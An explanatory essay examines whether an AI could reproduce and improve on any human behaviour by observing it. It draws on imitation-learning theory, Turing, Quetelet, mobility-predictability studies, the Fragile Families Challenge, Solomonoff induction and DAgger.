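# Can an AI reproduce and improve any human behaviour by observing it?

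## What does the claim say, and what does the objection say?

In imitation learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers train a system to choose the actions that human demonstrators chose. Examples include driving programs that copy drivers and the first stage of building a chatbot, when a language model learns to continue text that people wrote. A much broader view underlies this work. It holds that any human behaviour, from haggling to writing a novel, is a statistical regularity, so an AI with enough observations could reproduce it and then do it better. The objection, which draws on theories that divide the brain into specialised parts, is that an AI might copy the behaviour successfully without acquiring the motives of the people it copies.

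Commercial claims come close to the broad view. In *Predicting human behaviour*, Stafford quotes the company Simile, which is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". He argues that such prediction is hard and that language models may not help. But the broad view is about duplicating behaviour, which differs from predicting it more than it seems to.

### Behaviour as a policy

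To ask whether a machine has duplicated a behaviour, we need a definition of behaviour that leaves out what goes on inside the head. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a person or a machine by a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of what the agent has seen and done. The probability of action a after history h is written π(a | h), and for any history the probabilities of all the available actions add up to 1. Someone who always stops at a red light stops with probability 1, while someone who sometimes orders tea and sometimes coffee orders each with a probability between 0 and 1. Because h is the whole history and not just the present scene, a policy can describe people who learn, tire or change their minds.

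This definition separates prediction, reproduction and improvement, which people mix up in everyday speech. Prediction means saying in advance which single act a person will perform. Reproduction means choosing each act with the same probability as the person would in the same situation, so that the machine's π(a | h) equals the person's. Improvement means doing better than the observed people by a stated standard, such as games won or patients cured.

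A process can be reproduced accurately even when its individual outcomes can't be predicted reliably. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. The best bet is always six, and it loses half the time, no matter how many past throws the gambler has studied. Yet anyone with the right tools can load a second die in the same way, and over a long run nobody could tell the two apart. A machine that called "six" at every throw would have the best record a predictor could expect, but it would reproduce the die's behaviour badly because it would never produce the other faces.

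The mathematician Alan Turing used the same device in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the nervous system is continuous, while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. In a continuous system, a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows. Turing considered a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, and conceded that no digital computer could predict its exact answers. But if asked for the value of pi, the digital computer could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

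In Cohen and colleagues' human version, a travel agent finds restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she tells her restaurant team whether to look for lots of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a room worth photographing. She says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, but she works by intuition and could not write these probabilities down. If they are 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 2/3 for one client, her most likely set of answers is yes, yes, no, yes, which has probability 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30%. An observer who knew her policy perfectly would therefore still guess wrong for most requests. A machine that used the same four probabilities would serve the client just as well as she does.

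The clients in this example in effect test for reproduction, because a client leaves once some other set of probabilities fits the record of recommendations more than 100 times better than the correct set. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the learning program asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. This result illustrates the definition but is not evidence about real travel agents, because the agent was also simulated and her policy was guaranteed to be among the roughly half-million candidates the program considered.

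Prediction is often the harder of the two. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023) imagines someone who makes up nonsense words on request. Anybody can do that, but a mind that gave even 20% probability to the exact next word would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well. He puts language models in that mind's position, since their training rewards them for giving high probability to the word the writer actually wrote. He uses "predict" more loosely than the definition above, since a system that got all such probabilities right, given the text it had read, would count in this report as a reproduction. But his example shows that the probabilities depend on how much of the history the observer can see, which the definition leaves open. Someone who has read the speaker's diaries may have a fair chance of predicting a word that a stranger could only guess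 blindly.

A perfect copy of one person can be faster or cheaper than that person but cannot otherwise beat them, because the same policy does equally well on average in the same situations. To improve, a system has to depart from the policy it copied. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes one way this can happen. A computer learns to predict the answers of two people, each of whom is accurate only on questions close to their own experience. It can match each person on those questions and beat both on questions that fall in between.

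The broad view is also "high-level" in that the learner looks for regularities in what people do (the words they type, the things they buy, the chess moves they make) without simulating neurons, much as an insurer finds stable death rates in a population without examining a single heart. It does not require whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a specific human mind, which Armstrong (2013) mentions in *General purpose intelligence*. A defender who wants to avoid arguing about robot bodies can adopt Armstrong's suggestion of limiting human-level AI to tasks that a person could carry out over the internet, but this narrows the meaning of "any behaviour".

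### Four premises

Put this way, the broad view rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Regularity: people's behaviour follows policies with enough pattern in them for a learner to find.
2. Observation: watching what people do, in sufficient quantity, is enough to learn those policies.
3. Transfer: what the system has learned holds in situations that nobody observed.
4. Improvement: the system can go on to do better than the people, by some stated standard.

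The definition of a policy makes regularity look more trivial than it is. No one lives through the same complete history twice, so nobody can count how often a person orders tea after a particular history. A learner can learn to predict the person only if similar histories lead to similar probabilities, or if some manageable rule generates all the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues make this assumption explicit by requiring that the demonstrator's policy belong to a known list of candidates, which may be infinite. The list could, for instance, contain all programs that compute a policy within a certain time limit, with shorter programs counting as more probable at the start. They assume nothing else about the demonstrator.

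However, when their learner's leading candidates predict different actions by the demonstrator, it sometimes hands the decision to her and learns from her choice. It does this more often when the predictions differ more. These results therefore only partly support the observation premise, because the broad view is about learning from observation alone.

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system saw in training and those it meets in use, threatens transfer. An imitator causes some of this shift itself, because its actions change what it meets next. In one of the cases that Cohen and colleagues discuss, a sales representative deals with potential clients by email. One odd message from an imitator may draw an odd reply, and the exchange may soon reach a situation the representative never faced. No one can restart a relationship with a real client the way they can put a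 simulated driver into a new car after each crash. Even without such feedback, the training sample may be too narrow. Turing joked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He remarked in passing that human works and customs are poor material for induction, since reliable results require a survey of "a very large part of space-time".

To improve on the behaviour it observes, an AI needs a standard for what counts as better, and it is not obvious where that standard comes from. A record of people's actions includes their blunders. Cohen and colleagues distinguish pure imitation from work on systems that pursue the demonstrator's goals, which those systems must first infer.

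### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

A common reason for doubting regularity is that no set of rules could cover everything a person does. Turing discussed this as the "argument from informality of behaviour". A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green. If a fault lights both lamps at once, the driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later, and no rule book can cover every such case. Turing agreed, but he rejected the conclusion people drew from this. They argued, roughly, that anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, that nobody has such a set, and that therefore nobody is a machine.

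The inference is invalid, just as it would be invalid to argue that every poodle is a dog, so an animal that is not a poodle is not a dog. Turing suspected that people find the inference appealing because they confuse two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts that people can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak".

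The argument is valid if "laws of behaviour" replaces "rules of conduct". Turing held that a being is some sort of machine if and only if it obeys laws of behaviour, so a being without them would not be a machine. But the premise that there are no such laws is then unsupported. Anyone can see by reflection that the rules of conduct are incomplete. Only scientific observation could reveal laws of behaviour, and no amount of it would justify concluding that none exist.

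A policy belongs with the laws of behaviour because it includes the probability that this driver will stop at the double signal, whether or not the driver has a rule for that situation.

Turing's reply thus defends the regularity premise against one kind of refutation but gives no positive reason to believe it. His example is also a problem for the broad view. He reported that he had written a small program whose replies no observer could predict. If laws can exist and stay hidden from observers, a defender of the broad view has to argue for the observation premise separately.

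### Humans as algorithms

Armstrong supplies a positive basis for regularity, though as an assumption. His paper defends a version of the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He assumes that humans can be viewed as "non-deterministic algorithms". In a footnote, he justifies this by saying that every law of nature is algorithmic, with some randomness of known odds, and that nobody knows of an exception. He calls the premise "not vital to the paper" and uses it to compare the goals of different kinds of agent. When he posted the paper online for comment, one reader found it unclear whether the footnote was a stipulation or a report of what physicists believe. Anyone who wants to rely on the premise needs it to be a report.

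"Non-deterministic" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* distinguishes worlds in which some fundamental laws are probabilistic from worlds that have no laws, or whose laws don't cover everything. In his footnote, Armstrong places humans in a probabilistic world, where a person can fairly be compared to a loaded die. In a world only partly governed by laws, some acts might have no probability, in which case no policy would describe them.

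Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, defends a position close to that second possibility. He argues that few situations, if any, have a complete causal truth to them, and that causal regularity is much rarer than people suppose. On his account, humans are "dense concentrations of causal power" in a world where such power is scarce. A defender of the broad view can probably accept much of this, since rough statistical patterns may be enough for copying even where no complete causal story exists. The word "any" is harder to defend, because if Dupré is right, there may well be acts that have no stable probability for an AI to learn.

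Suppose instead that Armstrong is right and some algorithm produces what a person does. Observation still might not be enough, because an algorithm need not leave enough trace in behaviour for an observer to recover it, and Turing's little program was an algorithm too. The laws in the footnote apply to matter, so the odds they fix presumably depend on the detailed state of a brain, much of which never shows in behaviour. When Armstrong argues that engineers could build a machine with a given person's goals, the case he treats as immediate is whole brain emulation, which copies the mechanism rather than learning from behaviour. His premise does help in one way, because if a person is an algorithm, some program computes her policy. A learner of the kind that Cohen and colleagues describe can then have that program among its candidates, provided the program meets the time limit.

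### The modular objection

The objection starts from the view that the mind is a collection of modules, specialised parts that each work largely on their own information. *Modularity and Buzzy*, a summary of part of Robert Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, introduces this view with a thought experiment about a toy car that has sensors for light, temperature, organic material and oxygen. The car turns away from hot places and heads for light bulbs and destroys them, so an onlooker would say it dislikes both. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes an evolutionary account that describes the human mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". These programs handle tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators, and each responds to its own cues.

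According to the objection, human behaviour comes from modules of this sort, and an AI could observe and model them without being controlled by them, much as an engineer can work out what the toy car will do without feeling any urge to smash light bulbs. The AI could therefore copy what people do without acquiring their motives.

Someone who accepts this objection can also accept all four premises. The objector may grant that engineers can copy human behaviour, but disputes whether the things that govern human beings would also govern the copy. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued the opposite, that when a system reaches adult human level by absorbing human culture, the same training also sets its goals and gives it a human sense of which goals are stupid. Yudkowsky's post has an example that fits the objection better: an actress who knows you well can guess which errors you will make and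 perform them on stage without becoming as error-prone as you are. One critic replied to him that a fact about the training task does not settle what sort of system the training produces. The same caution applies to the modular objection, which shows at most that a copy could lack human motives. Whether a given training method produces such a copy is an empirical question.

A perfect reproduction would be as likely as the person to take any given action in every situation, so watching it could not reveal whether it acted from human motives. The two sides therefore expect different behaviour only where the reproduction is imperfect, especially in situations nobody observed, or where the system stops copying the person in order to do better.

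## How regular is human behaviour?

The broad view assumes that behaviour is regular enough for a learner to find patterns in it, and the oldest evidence for this comes from government records. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet studied French criminal court figures for 1826 to 1831 and found that nearly the same numbers of crimes recurred every year. The University of St Andrews' *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* quotes his claim that we can know in advance how many people will become murderers, forgers or poisoners, almost as we can predict births and deaths.

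People usually think before they marry, yet Quetelet found the yearly number of marriages so constant within each age group that he could draw up a scale of how likely people were to marry at each age (Hankins, 1908, *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*).

### Stable totals and single people

We can learn little about any one person from a stable total. Suppose that 7,500 people in a country of 15 million commit a crime each year. That total could arise if everyone had the same 1 in 2,000 chance of offending, and then knowing more about individuals would not help anyone predict who will offend. It could also arise if 7,500 particular people were certain to offend and nobody else ever did, so that an observer who knew them could name every offender in advance.

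Chance alone can keep such a total steady. If all 15 million people act independently with the same small probability, the total will typically differ from 7,500 by about 87 (the square root of 7,500), or little more than 1%. Quetelet's yearly counts of accused people in France ranged from about 7,000 to 8,000. That spread is too wide to come from independent chance alone, so the conditions behind the crimes probably changed somewhat from year to year.

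Quetelet thought that applying his laws to one man would be as mistaken as looking up the date of the man's death in a mortality table. He attributed the constancy of the totals to general social conditions, which affect everyone, and treated each person's free will as a small accidental influence that cancels out across many people. Hankins objected that if steady causes explain the steady totals, changes in those causes should explain the fluctuations, with no capricious element left over. He called "chance" in human conduct "merely a blanket term for our ignorance" of many minute causes. The totals can't settle this dispute, since they would look much the same whether individual acts were random or fully determined.

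An AI could generate the right number of weddings every year and still be wrong about every couple. This difference between accuracy about groups and accuracy about individuals also matters when AI systems stand in for survey respondents. To test how regular a single person is, a researcher needs many observations of that person and a way to measure how irregular their behaviour is.

### Entropy

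Entropy is the standard measure. If a person's next location is place i with probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely places 3 bits. The loaded die that lands on six half the time has an entropy of 2.16 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

The regularity of a sequence of events can be measured by the entropy of the next step given all the steps before it. For example, someone who alternates strictly between home and office spends half her time in each. Knowing only those proportions leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will be next, but also knowing the order of her past locations removes it.

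In 2010, the network scientist Chaoming Song and colleagues applied this idea to mobile phone records. According to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), they studied three months of anonymous records for 50,000 users from a pool of 10 million. Each record gave the phone tower nearest to the user at the time of a call. Most users had no record for about 70% of the hours, so the team estimated what the entropy would have been without the gaps and dropped the 5,000 users with the most missing hours.

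If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, the entropy would have been about 6 bits per hour, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. When the order and timing of visits were taken into account, the estimate fell to about 0.8 bits, which is less uncertainty than a choice between two equally likely places (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

### From entropy to a ceiling

Song and colleagues then used Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to calculate from the entropy the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach. Let Π be the share of hours in which the best possible predictor gives the correct place, and let N be the number of places the person visits.

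Suppose you want to tell a friend where the person went, and your friend already knows the prediction. You can first say whether the prediction was right, which takes H(Π) bits on average. If it was wrong, which happens in a share 1 − Π of cases, you must also say which of the other N − 1 places was the right one. This takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Your message fully identifies the location, so it has to carry at least S bits:

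S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

The right-hand side falls as Π rises above 1/N. The ceiling is therefore the value of Π at which the two sides are equal.

For a person with 11 possible places and an entropy of 0.80 bits, setting Π = 0.9 makes H(Π) 0.47 and the second term 0.1 × log₂ 10, or 0.33. These add up to 0.80, so no predictor can be right more than about 90% of the time. We can check the formula on the loaded die, which has six faces and an entropy of 2.16 bits. The formula gives a ceiling of 50%, which is how often a gambler wins by always betting on six.

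*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, stresses that the relation between entropy and the ceiling is not linear. With 11 places, doubling the entropy from 0.80 to 1.60 bits lowers the ceiling from 90% to about 76%, so the unavoidable errors more than double. At the same entropy, having more places raises the ceiling. With 64 places and 0.80 bits, it is about 93%, because each error can account for more of the uncertainty and so fewer errors are needed.

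Song and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy with which any algorithm could predict each phone user's location from their past movements. These limits clustered near 93%, and none was below 80%. They were about as high for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres as for those who stayed within ten kilometres.

### What the 93% depends on

This figure concerns only which tower a person will be near in the next hour, although the university's headline presented it as a finding about human behaviour in general. It is also an upper limit on the accuracy of such predictions, and Song and colleagues did not build a predictor that reached it. They did find that users were at their most usual place for a given hour of the week about 70% of the time.

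The length of the time step has a large effect on a predictor's accuracy. If someone changes location six times a day, each time in a different hour, a predictor that always guesses "the same place as before" will be right in 18 of 24 hours, or 75% of the time. With ten-minute steps, it will be right in 138 of 144, or 96%, though it still misses every move. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study that used precise location data from more than 400 people, raises this choice between minutes and hours. It also found that visits to new places, and to places people visited only once, were key limits on accuracy. A predictor that chooses from a list of known places cannot predict a first visit.

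The ceiling also depends on spatial resolution. A tower in the phone data covered about three square kilometres on average, so a walk from the office to a nearby café would often have counted as staying put. Later researchers recalculated the ceiling using GPS traces and got lower figures, which fell further at finer resolutions.

The source of the data can matter even more. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) compares three sets of location data. For users of Gowalla, an app where people announced their location, the ceilings on predictability peaked at about 40%, and 23 users never returned to any place they had visited. People are probably more likely to announce that they are at a restaurant than at home, so these records may leave out much of the routine that makes the phone users look regular.

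Some criticisms suggest that the ceiling is too low. Song and colleagues estimated entropy with a method related to file compression, in which more repetitive records compress to a shorter form. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly and usually exceeds it, especially when the record is short. Overestimating entropy lowers the calculated ceiling.

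*On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) similarly argues that the method ignores connections between distant parts of a person's record. It attributes this to Fano's inequality, which it says assumes a Markov process, where the next step depends only on the current state. This explanation seems mistaken, because the inequality holds for any kind of history. But a compression method may well miss long-range patterns in three months of data.

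So 93% is not a fixed property of human behaviour. The phone records do show that people have strong routines, which supports the regularity premise for one simple kind of behaviour. They show much less about what people do once they arrive. The tower records would be the same whether a person at home spent the evening sleeping, writing a novel or arguing with a sister.

### Predicting lives

Forecasts of how people's lives turn out have been much less successful. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for the same American families. The teams used data from a study of children born in large cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families and included 12,942 variables, collected from the child's birth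 to age nine through psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children.

The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and grit (roughly, perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. They could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the other half and used part of it for the final scores, with this measure:

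R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for a family, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. A team that predicted the average for everyone would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

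The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes, and combining them didn't improve them substantially. Every team did well on many of the same families and badly on the same few, typically those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades. The contest took place in 2017, so newer methods might find more in the same data. Still, if technique had been the main obstacle, the teams would probably have failed on different families.

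These results are compatible with the phone study because the tasks are so different. The phone study concerned where a person would be an hour later, and its records showed that person making the same kind of choice hundreds of times. Contest entrants had to predict a few events, some of them rare, years after the last background data. Several of the outcomes also depended on other people. Employers decide on layoffs and landlords on evictions, so even a perfect copy of the caregiver's policy would not be enough to predict either.

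More data may make behaviour easier to predict. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduces life2vec, a transformer, which is the type of neural network that underlies modern language models. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as heart attacks, pay rises and moves from the city to the countryside, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Its developers used it to predict when people would die and how they would differ in details of personality.

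*ASCENDgpt* (2025), which applies a similar approach to heart disease, reports that life2vec used Danish records covering more than six million people and scored 0.41 at predicting early death. The score is a corrected form of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In a group where half the people die, a model that correctly classified 70% of those who died and 70% of those who survived would score about 0.4.

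*ASCENDgpt* presents life2vec as proof that language-modelling techniques work on health histories. That seems fair, but life2vec's Matthews coefficient of 0.41 is still far from perfect prediction. The coefficient is a correlation between yes-or-no variables, and its square is about 0.17, roughly the level of the best scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, though the outcomes and populations differ too much for a close comparison. Death is also an awkward test of the broad view, because it depends heavily on age and illness as well as on people's choices.

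### Why predictions fail

A failed prediction can have at least three causes, and they have different consequences for an AI that is supposed to copy people.

Predictions may fail because the predictor lacks information. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the organisers left out genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and the background data stopped six years before the outcomes. A child's new school or a parent's illness in those years could have affected the outcomes without appearing in the data. If missing information is the problem, adding it should improve the predictions. A system that copies behaviour would face the same difficulty, because it can't reproduce a person's response to something if it never learns what the person was responding to.

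The outcome may instead be sensitive to small differences. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala compares forecasts about human societies with weather forecasts, in which small errors in the starting data grow over time. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. If an error doubles every day, for example, forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting data about a thousand times as accurate. Two almost identical families could have very different outcomes because one parent missed a bus to a job interview. Salganik and colleagues also suggest that research on the weather and the stock market could help explain why life outcomes are hard to predict.

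This sensitivity limits forecasting more than it limits copying. A system that copies the parent only needs to act as the parent would after missing the bus, without having foreseen that the parent would miss it. Sotala adds that people may be far from the limits of prediction, so an AI could still forecast much better than they do.

Finally, a person may give different responses to what appears to be the same situation. No predictor can get every such response right, but a copy can still succeed if it varies in the same way, like the second loaded die. Low predictability is therefore weak evidence against the regularity premise. The premise would be in doubt if the probabilities of the responses followed no pattern or changed too quickly for anyone to learn them.

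### Measuring inconsistency by retesting

Researchers can estimate how inconsistent people are by asking them the same questions twice, perhaps two weeks apart, and counting how often their answers agree. This agreement rate can differ from the highest accuracy a predictor could reach.

Suppose that every person has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability 0.9, independently each time. Two answers from the same person agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A predictor who knows everyone's usual answer is right 90% of the time, which is better than people do at matching their own earlier answers. More generally, if everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability p, and the agreement rate is a, then

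p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

In reality, some people are more consistent than others. Suppose that 64% of people never change their answer and the other 36% in effect toss a coin each time. The agreement rate is still 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, as before, but the best possible accuracy is now also 82%. An agreement rate of 82% therefore means that the best possible accuracy is somewhere between 82% and 90%. Further rounds of questions would narrow this range by showing how consistent each person is.

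For scores on a scale, the correlation between the two rounds, r, also shows how accurate predictions can be. If each score is a stable part plus noise that is independent and equally large in each round, r is the share of the variation that comes from the stable part, and someone who knew that part exactly would reach an R² of r. All six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge came from self-reports, so this kind of noise must explain some of the poor results, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. If noise alone had limited the best R² for grades to 0.2, two reports of the same child's grades would have to correlate at only about 0.2.

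People who remember their first answers may repeat them in a retest, which makes them look more consistent than they are. People who have changed their minds for good reasons look less consistent. The second round also never repeats the situation of the first, because the person has already answered the questions once and lived through two more weeks. Apparent inconsistency may be the effect of something nobody recorded, such as a bad night's sleep. If Hankins was right about chance, all inconsistency has unrecorded causes like this, and a retest measures how much the observer is missing.

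A retest also works only for behaviour that people can repeat. A researcher can ask someone twice which party they support, but can't have them decide twice, from the same starting point, whether to emigrate or whom to marry. So nobody can directly test whether that person would reliably make the same choice or might as easily have chosen differently.

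## What can be learned by watching, and what cannot?

Even if a person's behaviour follows a pattern, an AI has to find that pattern in a limited record of what the person did, and then use it in situations the record doesn't contain. The observation and transfer premises are that it can do both. In theory, the best case for observation is a predictor that eventually learns to predict almost any source of data just by watching it.

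### The ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting a sequence of symbols, which could be a coded record of everything a person does. The method considers every program that might be producing the sequence. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. After each new symbol, programs that gave it a low probability lose weight. The next prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

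The guarantee is easiest to derive for a source with no randomness. Suppose the shortest program for the source is K bits long. This program starts with a weight of 2^−K and never makes a mistake, so the predictor gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least 2^−K, however long the sequence is. That probability is also the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that the predictor gave to each true symbol in turn. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln pₜ is at most K ln 2. Because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, it follows that

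Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ K ln 2 ≈ 0.69K

The left-hand side adds up all the probability that the predictor ever gives to wrong symbols. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this total cannot exceed 693, even if the sequence never ends. Over the first million symbols, the average error is therefore at most 0.07%.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this bound and explains that Solomonoff extended the result in 1978 to sources that involve chance. For these, the expected total of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones has a limit, which again depends on K. The predictor's probabilities therefore approach those of the source, which is what reproduction requires. The theorem does not require any situation to occur twice. It assumes only that some program computes the source's probabilities, which would be true of people if Armstrong is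 right that humans are algorithms.

Nobody can build this predictor, however, because no program can compute the weighted average (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). The guarantee may also be weak for anything as complicated as a person. Suppose someone's behaviour had no randomness and the shortest program for it had a billion bits (an illustrative figure). The total error could then be as high as 693 million. At one prediction per second, the bound would allow the predictor to be completely wrong for the first 22 years. It would probably do much better if it had already watched other people, because it would need to learn only how this person differs from them.

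The bound covers only the sequence the source produces. It doesn't limit the predictor's errors in situations that never arose, and it assumes that the predictor's output doesn't affect what comes next.

Real systems can at best approximate the ideal predictor, and even a close approximation can perform very badly on a particular source. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that differ from the ideal one by a small amount η, averaged over the sequences that the ideal predictor expects. For infinitely many sources, the worst of these predictors has a total squared error of at least the order of K + η2^K. With K = 30 and η = 0.001, the second term is about a million. A source with a long program has so little weight in the average that a predictor can be wrong about it repeatedly while η stays small. Language models learn from human text, not the output of random programs,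 so their errors on human behaviour may be far smaller than in this worst case, but Solomonoff's guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

### Hidden rules

An observer may have enough information to identify a rule and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Turing's 1950 paper gives an example, a small program that ran on the Manchester computer and used 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

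Suppose each unit held one binary digit, so there were at most 2^1000 such programs. If the wrong programs give effectively random replies, each has about a 1 in 10^16 chance of matching a given sixteen-figure reply. About twenty replies would then be enough to single out the right program, and an observer could collect them in under a minute. But a computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 10^292 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

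Turing issued a challenge but didn't prove that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers have since given such challenges a firmer basis. In the 1980s, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions, which are rules that are quick to compute with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell the outputs from random numbers, even if the observer chooses the inputs. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning some kinds of rule that seem simple, including logical formulas, from examples is as hard as breaking well-known codes. These results rest on the unproved but widely held assumption that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, have no fast solution.

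Human behaviour can include the output of a cipher, even though people probably don't run ciphers in their heads. Someone who logs in to her bank may type a six-digit code that a small device generates with a cipher. An AI could watch thousands of her log-ins and then type codes that look like hers, but the bank would reject them. If the AI could also read the device's screen, it could easily type the correct code. So the word "any" in the broad view is too strong for an AI that sees only what she types.

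Ordinary behaviour is probably not this hard to learn. Children pick up languages and customs from the people around them, so there must be a feasible way to learn those. But children do more than watch, and they start with a human brain.

### Rare situations

An event may be missing from a record because it never happens or because it is rare. Suppose an event has probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n occasions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after n observations without the event, a rate as high as about 3/n is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level.

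Suppose an AI has watched a shop assistant deal with 1,000 angry customers and has never seen her shout back. She might still shout at three in every thousand on average, or about 3,000 in a million. An AI that never shouted would match what it had seen, and an employer might prefer it, but it would not reproduce her behaviour accurately.

It's even harder to learn how a person responds to a rare situation. If Turing's faulty signal, with red and green lit together, appears at one junction in a million, an observer would have to watch about three million junctions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. One sighting would show what the driver did on that occasion, but not how likely she was to do it.

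Developers can partly solve this problem by pooling the records of many people, since an event that is rare in one person's life may be common in a large population. The AI then learns how drivers in general respond to the double signal. To reproduce this driver's response, it has to assume either that she responds as they do or that her other behaviour shows how she differs from them.

### Compounding errors

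Like the imitator of the sales representative, a system that acts on what it has learned can make mistakes that lead it into unfamiliar situations. Suppose that an imitator chooses the wrong action in 1% of the situations the demonstrator encounters, and that a task takes 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the imitator would make an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake per task.

Now suppose that after its first mistake the imitator is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. Let ε be the error rate and T the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is therefore at most

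ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 50.5. The exact figure is about 37, because a first mistake at step t requires no earlier mistakes. Ross and Bagnell had proved that the extra cost never exceeds T²ε, which here is 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T. A cost of 100 in a 100-step task means failing at every step, so the T²ε bound guarantees nothing about an imitator that has only watched, even if its error rate is 1%.

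Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method in which the demonstrator corrects the imitator. Developers first train the imitator on demonstrations and then let it act. The demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation the imitator reached. The developers add these answers to the training data and retrain the imitator. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the imitator's mistakes produce.

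To see why this helps, let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The imitator makes Tε mistakes on average, so the average extra cost is at most uTε. If the demonstrator can always recover at a cost of 1, then with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 this bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a mistake is irreparable, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

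In one experiment, a person steered a kart around a floating track in a video game, and a simple program learned to steer from her demonstrations. When the program only copied her, more laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A program that only copied it often got stuck right up against obstacles, where it had never seen the demonstrator.

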